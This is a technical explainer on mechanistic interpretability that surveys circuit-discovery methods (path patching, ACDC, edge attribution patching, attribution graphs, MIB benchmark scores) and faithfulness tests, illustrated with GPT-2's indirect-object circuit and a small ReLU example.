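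### Working backward to the circuit

To find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the name movers' queries as the receiver. In the last step, the name movers now recompute their outputs from the changed queries, so the procedure measures the indirect effect on the output through the name movers. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers repeated this backward search until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

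| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
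| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

The four S-inhibition heads ("S" is for "subject") could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the position where it first appeared. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues gave the heads outputs from sentences in which one signal or both had changed. The results fit

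logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal is 1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it points to the wrong person, and the name signal is 0 if the name is unrelated. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", so the model relies more on where John appeared than on his name. A list of important heads would not contain this information.

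The backup heads show why it matters whether the other heads stay fixed. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour. This ablation alone therefore understates how much the name movers matter. Path patching avoids this error by preventing the other heads from reacting. Neuron v in the running example similarly comes on when b is removed, but most of the backup heads were already slightly active.

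A route from a head through several MLP layers to the output counts as "direct" here, because the MLP layers recompute in step 3. Wang and colleagues didn't study the MLP layers in detail. They found that removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers made the model fail. The circuit describes how attention heads pass names along, but leaves out something in the MLP layers that the model needs.

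### Hypotheses about many paths

Wang and colleagues patched one path at a time. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. To test a claim that only certain paths matter, they give all the other paths a different input and check whether the output stays the same.

To do this, they need to change the input to one path without affecting another that shares some of its components. They copy the shared components until every path has its own input. For a network with two layers and skip connections, the output is

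f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

With separate inputs this becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, the network computes the same function as before. To test the claim that the route through f₀ and then f₁ doesn't matter, we change only x₃. The contribution of f₀ that skips f₁ keeps its original value, because it depends on a separate copy of the input.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure success by the share of the effect that a hypothesis explains:

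1 − (average change with only the unimportant paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched)

They applied this to *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "Nathan" has appeared earlier in a text, a later "N" makes "athan" much more likely. The standard explanation is that one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the mark to find what followed "N" last time. They tested this explanation on a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. In these tests, 0% means the hypothesis does as badly as patching every path through the two induction heads.

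| Hypothesis | Share explained |
|---|---|
| The standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also allow the first-layer heads to pass on information about the token they are at | 48.6% |
| Also allow matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also allow one induction head to repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them | 73.5% |

The standard explanation is correct but accounts for less than a third of what these two heads do. The last addition to it came from examining individual words on which the patched model differed from the original. When "Newport" appeared again after "Newport Folk", the original model predicted "Folk", but the next word was "Jazz". The patched model did better on this word because it was worse at induction. It did worse than the original on other words that had already appeared, even when induction didn't help predict them, which suggested a second tendency to repeat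 earlier words.

The choice of replacement input determines what such a test can find. In a second experiment, GPT-2 small continued prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", which it completes with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the input to head 5.6 with random noise, but only to 88.0% when the replacement came from a prompt with a different number. The head may help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, which is true of both prompts. It belongs in an explanation of why the model answers with a number at all, but not in an explanation of how the model uses the particular number.

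### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates this search. The algorithm takes a set of prompts, a matching set of altered prompts and a threshold τ.

1. Draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them.
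2. Run the altered prompts and store the value on every edge.
3. Start at the output. Replace one incoming edge's value with the stored one and run the original prompts.
4. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's. If the distance grows by less than τ, leave the edge replaced for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. After testing all the edges into a node, move to the next node back and repeat.

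The distance D is normally the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. If G is the full model and H the circuit so far, ACDC removes an edge e when

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small gives higher probability to endings greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The resulting circuit contained all five types of component those researchers had identified. For comparison, the circuit found by hand for identifying indirect objects has 1,041 edges in the same graph.

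In the running example, ACDC avoids the error that pruning makes with the pathway through neuron v. With 0 as the altered input and the squared difference as the distance, ACDC starts at y and removes the edge from v, which carries 0 in both runs. When it reaches b, turning v on can no longer affect the output. ACDC returns the path x → a → u → y, which again omits b's inhibition.

When two edges cancel each other out, ACDC keeps both, because it tests edges one at a time and removing either alone changes the score considerably. The pruning objective tends to drop both.

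But in practice it often misses components that work against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers only with very small thresholds, and not at all when they used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence. Removing such a component improves the logit difference, so an algorithm that keeps only what is needed to preserve performance discards it.

Testing one edge at a time has two further weaknesses. First, the result can depend on the order of the tests. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, so ACDC drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected the result. Second, the threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the distance but not the total increase, so a thousand removals that each fall just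 short of τ could together add almost 1,000τ.

The choice of replacement values also affects the result. On two tiny transformers that run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from altered inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros. In real language models, Conmy and colleagues preferred values from other prompts, because zeros are further from what the model normally produces.

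The main practical problem is the amount of computation required. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that ACDC needs a separate run for every edge, so GPT-2 small takes roughly 32,000 runs over the set of prompts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses ACDC as its example of automated circuit discovery.

### Estimating every edge from a gradient

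*Edge attribution patching* replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. If e is the value on an edge in the original run and e′ its value in the altered run, the estimated effect of patching the edge is

(e′ − e) · ∂M/∂e

where M is the metric, such as the logit difference, and the dot means that we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. Two forward runs supply e and e′ for all the edges, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks edges by the size of this estimate, ignoring its sign, and keeps the top k. A negative name mover can therefore rank as high as a positive one.

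The estimate has the same weakness as gradient times activation. If e′ is zero, the two differ only in sign. The edge from b to v in the running example therefore scores zero.

The choice of metric can also make every gradient zero. The KL divergence between the original model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. One has to use another metric, such as the logit difference, although ACDC usually uses the KL divergence.

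*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) therefore combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the original and the altered run, which helps when the gradient at the starting point is unrepresentative. With a single step, the combined method is the same as edge attribution patching.

| Method | Passes through the model for each batch of prompts |
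|---|---|
| ACDC | About 32,000 forward for GPT-2 small |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients variant | About 5 forward and 5 backward |

Two steps produced a poor circuit for the "greater than" task, but any number from three to fifty gave similarly good results on three tasks. The paper uses five steps, far fewer than is normal for integrated gradients. The scores from so few steps are poor estimates of what patching each edge would do, so they shouldn't be read as measured effects. The circuits still work well because selecting one only requires ranking the important edges above the unimportant ones, which is easier than estimating their effects.

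Like NeuronIntGrad, the variant still misses b, because v stays off at every step.

Several later methods try to avoid these problems. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't rely on patching or non-zero gradients. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) aim to improve circuits by isolating the effects of paths. This addresses a gap, because important edges can form unimportant paths.

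### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and MLP layers shows which components matter, but not what each one does. MLP layers are particularly hard to interpret because their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced *attribution graphs*, which replace the MLP layers with something easier to interpret.

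The replacement is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. It consists of many *features*, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a city or the plural form of a noun.

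Features still influence one another through attention, which is not linear. The researchers therefore fix the attention patterns at the values they have on the prompt in question. They do the same with the numbers that the model divides by to keep the stream at a standard size. With these fixed, as the summary in *Paper of the Day* explains, the effects of features on one another become linear. The total input to feature t is then

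Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ + a constant

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ combines all the direct routes from s to t through the stream and the fixed heads. The strength of the edge from s to t is aₛwₛₜ. This is gradient times activation again, but with the attention patterns held constant.

The steps for making a graph are as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active, together with the attention patterns.
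2. Add an *error node* wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layer, to make up the difference.
3. Compute the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the output.
4. Prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes.
5. Group similar features, then test the resulting explanation on the original model.

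For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a pruned graph might run from the token "Dallas" to a feature for Texas and from there to the output "Austin". The fifth step would be to suppress the Texas feature in the original model and check that "Austin" becomes less likely. Replacing the Texas feature with one for California should make "Sacramento" more likely. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, lets users run such tests by setting features to any value.

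The interventions are essential because the graph describes the replacement model, not the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder matches the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. Error nodes correct the output on the prompt being studied, so the graph ends with the original model's output whether or not its features explain it. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, a large part of the computation remains unexplained.

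Fixing the attention patterns has a similar drawback, because the graph can then show that a head carried information from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. For the indirect-object task, this would leave out the main function of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. The graph could show "Mary" reaching the output without showing how the model ruled out "John".

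The sum over active paths of a ReLU network has the same limitation, because it takes the gates as given. Features that are inactive on the prompt aren't in the graph, so the graph doesn't show when one feature keeps another inactive, as b does to v.

When Anthropic released tools for other researchers in May 2025, it said the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues present their results together. Arora and colleagues' 2026 work on verb agreement offers a way to avoid the replacement by using connections between the model's original neurons, which need no transcoder and therefore no error nodes.

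### Removing a path or keeping only that path

A patched path can have more than one effect, depending on what happens to the other paths. Liu and colleagues use their function d = a + b − ab to compare patching with path contributions. Giving every path its own input, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do, turns it into

a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂

The first two terms come from the direct paths, and the product is what the two paths through c compute together. Using zero as the replacement input, we can patch a single path and leave the others unchanged ("remove one"), or patch every path except that one ("keep one"). The results for a = b = 2 are as follows.

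| Path | Contribution | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

For any a and b, each path through c has an effect of −ab if we remove it and 0 if we keep only that path, because the product is zero unless both inputs are present. Adding the two paths' effects therefore counts the product twice if we measure them by removal, and omits it if we measure them by keeping one path at a time. The Shapley value averages the two cases and gives each path −ab/2, the same as its path contribution.

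Liu and colleagues point out that this match holds whenever the output is linear in each path's input separately. In a fully linear network, remove-one patching also gives the same answer. ReLUs break this condition, and the methods disagree in the running example.

| Path | Contribution | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → a → u → y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x → a → v → y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
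| x → b → v → y | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Here removing the path through b reveals b's inhibition, which path contribution misses.

To find out how much this matters in a trained network, Liu and colleagues returned to neuron 13 in their digit reader. They took its 100 strongest paths to the output for 3 and, using images of 3, measured the effect of removing each path in 3,001 *contexts*. In one context, the rest of the network was unchanged. In the others, they set each of the other 127 neurons in the first hidden layer to its baseline value with a probability of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, with 1,000 contexts for each probability. A path's effect varied considerably between contexts, but the path contribution was usually close to the middle of the range.

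This is good evidence that large path contributions correspond to real causal effects. It is weaker evidence that path contribution finds all the important paths, because Liu and colleagues chose the 100 paths by their contributions. A path like the one through b, which has zero contribution but a large effect when removed, couldn't have been among them. A fairer test would also include paths chosen by their patching effect, or at random. The contexts also never changed neuron 13's other paths, which are the most likely to interact with the path being tested.

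A second experiment partly fills this gap by patching many of the neuron's paths at once. For each of the ten digits and each of the ten outputs, Liu and colleagues patched all of neuron 13's paths with positive contributions, then all those with negative contributions, and finally all 16,384 paths. Each time, the change in the output was close to the sum of the patched paths' contributions. Strong interactions that path contribution missed should have produced larger discrepancies when thousands of paths were removed together. Patching the positive and negative paths separately also reveals the cancellation at neuron 13, so it isn't just a product of the formula.

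Liu and colleagues argue that patching makes one large change, which can push a network outside its normal range, while path contribution adds up many small ones. But most of the points on path contribution's straight line are also unnatural inputs. Halfway between the Mary sentence and the Anna sentence, each name would be a blend of two names, which never occurs in real text. Path patching at least starts from two ordinary sentences, although it combines their values in ways neither sentence would produce. Liu and colleagues also made both of their comparisons on a digit reader. A transformer could show much larger differences between contexts, because its attention multiplies signals from different paths.

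## Testing a pathway by removing or keeping it

To check whether a pathway accounts for an output, researchers replace either all the activations outside the pathway or only those inside it, then measure the output again.

Let C be the pathway, N the whole network and m the measure of the output, which could be the logit difference for the sentence about Mary and John. Then m(C) is the value of m when the parts in C work normally and all other parts have replacement activations. The value is m(∅) when every part has a replacement activation, and m(N∖C) when only the parts in C do. Four tests use these quantities.

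| Test | Question | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Can the pathway produce the output by itself? | m(C) ≈ m(N) |
| Necessity | Does the network need the pathway? | m(N∖C) ≈ m(∅) |
| No missing parts | Does removing some of the pathway have the same result with and without the rest of the network? | m(C∖K) ≈ m(N∖K) for every set K inside C |
| Minimality | Does every part of the pathway matter? | m(C∖{j}) differs from m(C) for every part j |

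The test for missing parts includes sufficiency and necessity, because K can be empty or the whole pathway. Some researchers call the property it tests completeness, but it is unrelated to contributions adding up to the output difference. Testing every K is rarely practical. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million possible sets K, so one has to test a sample.

This simple form of minimality counts redundant parts as useless, because removing only one of them changes nothing. A more lenient form only requires that removing each part makes a difference once some other parts are gone.

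### Normalised faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, express sufficiency as a score, *normalised faithfulness*:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

A score of 0 means that the pathway does no better than a network with everything replaced, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure necessity on the same scale:

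[m(N) − m(N∖C)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John". When every activation comes from a prompt whose right answer is "John", the model scores "John" 1 point higher, so m(∅) = −1. If the pathway alone puts "Mary" ahead by 3, its faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If removing the pathway lowers the lead from 4 to 2.5, its necessity is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. The pathway keeps 80% of the effect without the rest of the network, and the rest keeps 70% without the pathway, so each can compensate for much of the loss of the other.

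Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that at first suggest the wrong grammatical structure, and reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The first circuit probably scored so high because it left out many features that favour the other reading. A score far above 1 therefore means that the circuit fails to reproduce the model's behaviour, just as a score far below 1 does.

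The running example shows how the four tests can give different results. It has a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), u = ReLU(a), v = ReLU(a − 2b) and y = u + v. The input is x = 1, and the replacement value is zero.

| Pathway | Sufficiency | Necessity | No missing parts | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, u | 1 | 1 | passes | passes |
| a, v | 1 | 1 | fails | passes |
| a, b, u | 1 | 1 | fails | fails |
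| a, b, u, v | 1 | 1 | passes | fails |

Pruning can select the pair a and v even though v is dead in the full network. This pair passes three of the four tests, but it passes the necessity test only because a is necessary to the network. It fails the test for missing parts because removing v lowers the pathway's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the full network's output at 1.

Adding b to the pathway of a and u makes the result worse. Removing b then raises the full network's output to 2 but leaves the pathway's output at 1, because the pathway lacks v. Although b affects the full network, a and u alone pass every test because none of their tests removes b and keeps v.

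### The choice of replacement

Removing a part of the network means replacing its activation, usually with zero, random noise, its average over a set of inputs (*mean* replacement) or its value on one other input (*resampling*). If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every prompt in the dataset, setting it to zero may change the output considerably. Mean replacement and resampling from another prompt in the dataset would change nothing, because they remove only the information that varies between prompts.

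Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit is correct. They studied a tiny transformer that runs a known program and reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing this connection's values with those from another text (resampling) changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the connection. If the values are replaced with zero, the circuit has to include it.

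This explains why ACDC did poorly when Conmy and colleagues tested it on such transformers with resampled values. They had defined the correct circuits as those needed when values are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the circuits needed under resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered those circuits perfectly.

For the sentence about Mary and John, zero replacement tests both how the model determines that the next word should be a name and how it selects the name. Mean replacement over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the selection. Both are reasonable to study, but a circuit that accounts for one may not account for the other.

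### One circuit, many scores

The replacement is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide the model, whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. They can replace the circuit or everything outside it. They can either damage a normal run or start with an altered prompt and restore the original activations. Seven earlier studies each combined these choices differently.

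Restoring a circuit on an altered prompt is a weaker test than removing everything else on the original prompt, because the restored activations can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Replacing those edges prevents this.

Miller and colleagues then retested the 26-head circuit for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had originally reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. (This figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting m(∅).)

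| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole nodes | Higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Replace activations at every word position, ignoring the positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the correct name second | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Higher |

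Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at particular word positions, so the natural test is to replace edges at those positions. That test gave a median score well over 100%.

The last row of the table concerns only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.5 / 2.05, or 73%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is near zero can dominate an average of percentages, and some of Miller and colleagues' prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

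Dividing the averages avoids these extremes but hides the variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This matters especially if the circuit is meant to explain one decision. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Their experiments are from 2024 and mostly concern circuits that people had found by hand in small models. Since then, researchers have mainly responded by fixing the choices in advance, so that the scores of different methods are at least comparable.

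### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, usually called MIB, supplies the prompts, the replacement values and the measures. It covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses only combinations of model and task in which the model is reasonably accurate.

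Each prompt comes with a fixed altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations. A method has to rank the model's parts, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. If k is the share of edges kept and C_k the circuit of that size, the two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

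CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. It suits finding parts that help the model give the right answer. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. It penalises a circuit that outperforms the model as well as one that falls short. Both measures replace a separate test of minimality, because a good method has to do well with small circuits too.

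The table averages the scores in Mueller and colleagues' paper and in a later report on a competition, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each of eleven combinations of model and task counts equally.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
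| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean replacement | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Random edges | 0.72 | – |

Integrated gradients over inputs score best on both CPR and CMD. They beat plain edge attribution patching by a large margin on CPR but a tiny one on CMD. On the hardest science questions, the plain version has the better CMD for Llama, 0.18 against 0.22. Choosing edges instead of nodes matters more for CMD, as does using the same kind of replacement to find and test a circuit.

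Measuring the exact effect of every edge doesn't always work better than estimating it. On the indirect-object task, exact measurement was best for GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but scored 0.49 for Qwen, where integrated gradients over inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

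The benchmark's most direct check uses a fifth model, which the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks an edge from that circuit above an edge outside it. Integrated gradients over activations scored 0.81, and edge attribution patching with mean replacement scored 0.78. Integrated gradients over inputs, the best method overall, scored 0.71, and exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random. This result comes from only one artificial model, but it suggests that the method that finds the most faithful circuits may not be the best at finding the mechanism.

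### Newer entries and the problem of overshooting

Three teams submitted eight methods to Arad and colleagues' competition. A combination of four existing methods raised CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores did not reliably keep the same sign across random samples of the prompts, which gave very low CMD scores on several tasks. Brunello and colleagues' method, which scores whole paths, had a CMD of 0.02 on the same GPT-2 task but 0.57 for Qwen, not far below the 0.72 for random edges.

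*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger improvement. Its method, MAttr, led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a score for each part of the model. At every training step, it picks a random circuit size and blends each part's normal activation with its replacement, keeping more of the normal activation for parts with higher scores. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because the size keeps changing, one training run produces a ranking for circuits of every size.

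A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' average preference for the right answer, measured from m(∅), is 5.6 times the full model's. Such circuits are useful for finding parts that support an answer, but they aren't faithful copies of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the node circuits released with MAttr, and their figures imply an average CMD of about 0.92. This is worse than the 0.72 for random edges in the original benchmark, almost certainly because CMD penalises overshooting.

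Arora and colleagues acknowledge that scores above 1 at some sizes can make up for poor scores at others. They also note that CPR gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges count for about 1% of the total, while those with more than half count for 50%. Even a random ranking therefore gets about 0.25, because its faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes every edge.

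They propose a second measure, *compactness*, the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original answer above the altered one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. MAttr scores highest on this measure for some kinds of unit and slightly below integrated gradients for others. Its small circuits therefore usually rank the right answer higher, though they are often much more confident than the model.

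*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits with the same number of edges in models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and shows that the choice of method can matter a lot when circuits are small. In the four larger models, circuits from ACDC kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients kept only 2% to 15%. The gradient method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. Mueller and colleagues didn't include ACDC in their MIB comparison, so its ranking is no reason to prefer the gradient method when the goal is a small circuit.

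All these scores are averages over datasets. They don't carry over to attribution graphs, which describe a single prompt and use features from a replacement model.

### Keeping and removing favour different circuits

MIB measures only sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure necessity and check for damage to other tasks. They take a circuit's necessity for the task in question, capped at 1, and subtract its average necessity for the model's other tasks, counting negative values as 0. Without such a check, a circuit can score well by including something that every task needs. In GPT-2, for example, replacing only the first MLP layer's output disables every task they tested.

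Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of attention heads do the most damage when replaced together. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. The table gives average scores over five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The scoring gives extra weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting.

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Necessity minus damage to other tasks |
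|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

(Except for MAttr, the rival methods rank heads by their signed effects, which worked better on average than ignoring the sign.)

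MAttr almost matches the best methods on sufficiency but does worse on necessity. Its training replaces everything outside the circuit, whereas JuntaLearner's replaces the circuit itself, so each does best on the test that resembles its training. The last column is useful because it shows whether removing a circuit also harms other tasks. In Qwen3, the circuits found by integrated gradients were among the most necessary on four of the five tasks, but for three tasks, removing the circuit harmed the other tasks more than the intended one.

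JuntaLearner's lead over exact patching is only 0.01, too small to show that searching for sets of heads finds better circuits. Its advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

### States the network never meets

All these tests face the objection that replacing some of a network's activations may put it in a state that no real input produces, so its behaviour there may not show how it normally works. Miller and colleagues regard zeros and random noise as the worst replacements, because both can take a model far outside its usual range.

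The standard response is resampling, which Mueller and colleagues favour because it gives each part an activation that it would have on some input. But natural activations can still form an unnatural combination. In the running example, if we keep x = 1 and replace b with its value at x = 0.25, then a is 1 and b is 0.25, which are both ordinary values. But v becomes ReLU(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, although it is off for every possible input. Resampling makes such combinations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

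Small-step methods such as integrated gradients and path contribution move the whole input gradually instead of replacing single parts of the network. Liu and colleagues argue that an intervention doesn't explain a neuron's effect in the original network, because it compares that network with a modified one. Moving the input gradually keeps the activations consistent with one another at every step, but the inputs along the way may still be unnatural, and these methods miss b's inhibition in the running example.

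Neither reply is enough by itself. If removing a part gives the same result with several kinds of replacement, and a small-step method agrees, the result is unlikely to be caused by one unnatural state. If the results disagree, we need to check which other parts the intervention switched on.

### Networks that compensate

The second objection is that removing an important part may have little effect because other parts compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the *Hydra effect*. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing a layer of a language model can trigger *self-repair* in later layers.

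The same effect appears in the running example if the output is y = b + v instead of u + v. At x = 1, b is 1 and v is 0, so b supplies the whole output. But removing b raises v to 1, so y is still 1 and b has no effect by the removal test.

Philosophers call this problem *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, but her throw was still the cause. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. In the earlier example, this means holding v at 0 while removing b, which lowers y from 1 to 0.

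Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the same idea to the name movers in GPT-2, which copy "Mary" to the output. Replacing them lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while replacing their backups lowered it by 0.74, so the backups seem more important by this test. When the researchers also held randomly chosen later heads at their original activations and averaged over many such choices, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

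Holding later parts fixed worked well here, but it doesn't always help. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues added this method to JuntaLearner, holding all later heads fixed lowered the circuits' scores for task specificity, sufficiency and necessity on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised specificity but lowered the other two. Replacing whole sets of heads together was more reliable. It can also reveal compensation, because a set may include both a part and its backup. In the modified example, removing b and v together lowers y to 0.

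Self-repair also complicates the test for missing parts. In the modified example, the network used only b, but b fails the test because the full network still works without it. To pass, the pathway would also have to include a and v, which contributed nothing to the original output. The test correctly rejects a and v in the original example, but here it also rejects the correct explanation.

### What each test establishes

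A pathway that passes the sufficiency test can produce the output, given whatever information the replacement activations still contain. With resampling, the pathway accounts for the difference between two prompts but may depend on everything they have in common. An average score near 1 doesn't show that the pathway is sufficient for any particular prompt.

A pathway passes the necessity test if the network fails when the pathway is disrupted and the remaining parts can't make up for it. Showing that the pathway is specific to one task also requires evidence that the network can still do other tasks without it. A pathway can fail the test even if the network used it, because there may have been a backup.

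The test for missing parts supports the broadest claim, that the pathway responds to damage in the same way as the full network. To pass, a pathway may need to include backups that were idle on the original input. A pathway that passes the minimality test has no idle parts, but a smaller pathway made of different parts could still exist.

None of the four tests shows what the parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as MIB test only the location of a circuit, and that explaining its components still largely requires human analysis. More generally, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that experiments such as ablation can show that an explanation is consistent with a model's behavior on the tested inputs, but can't prove that it must hold on others.

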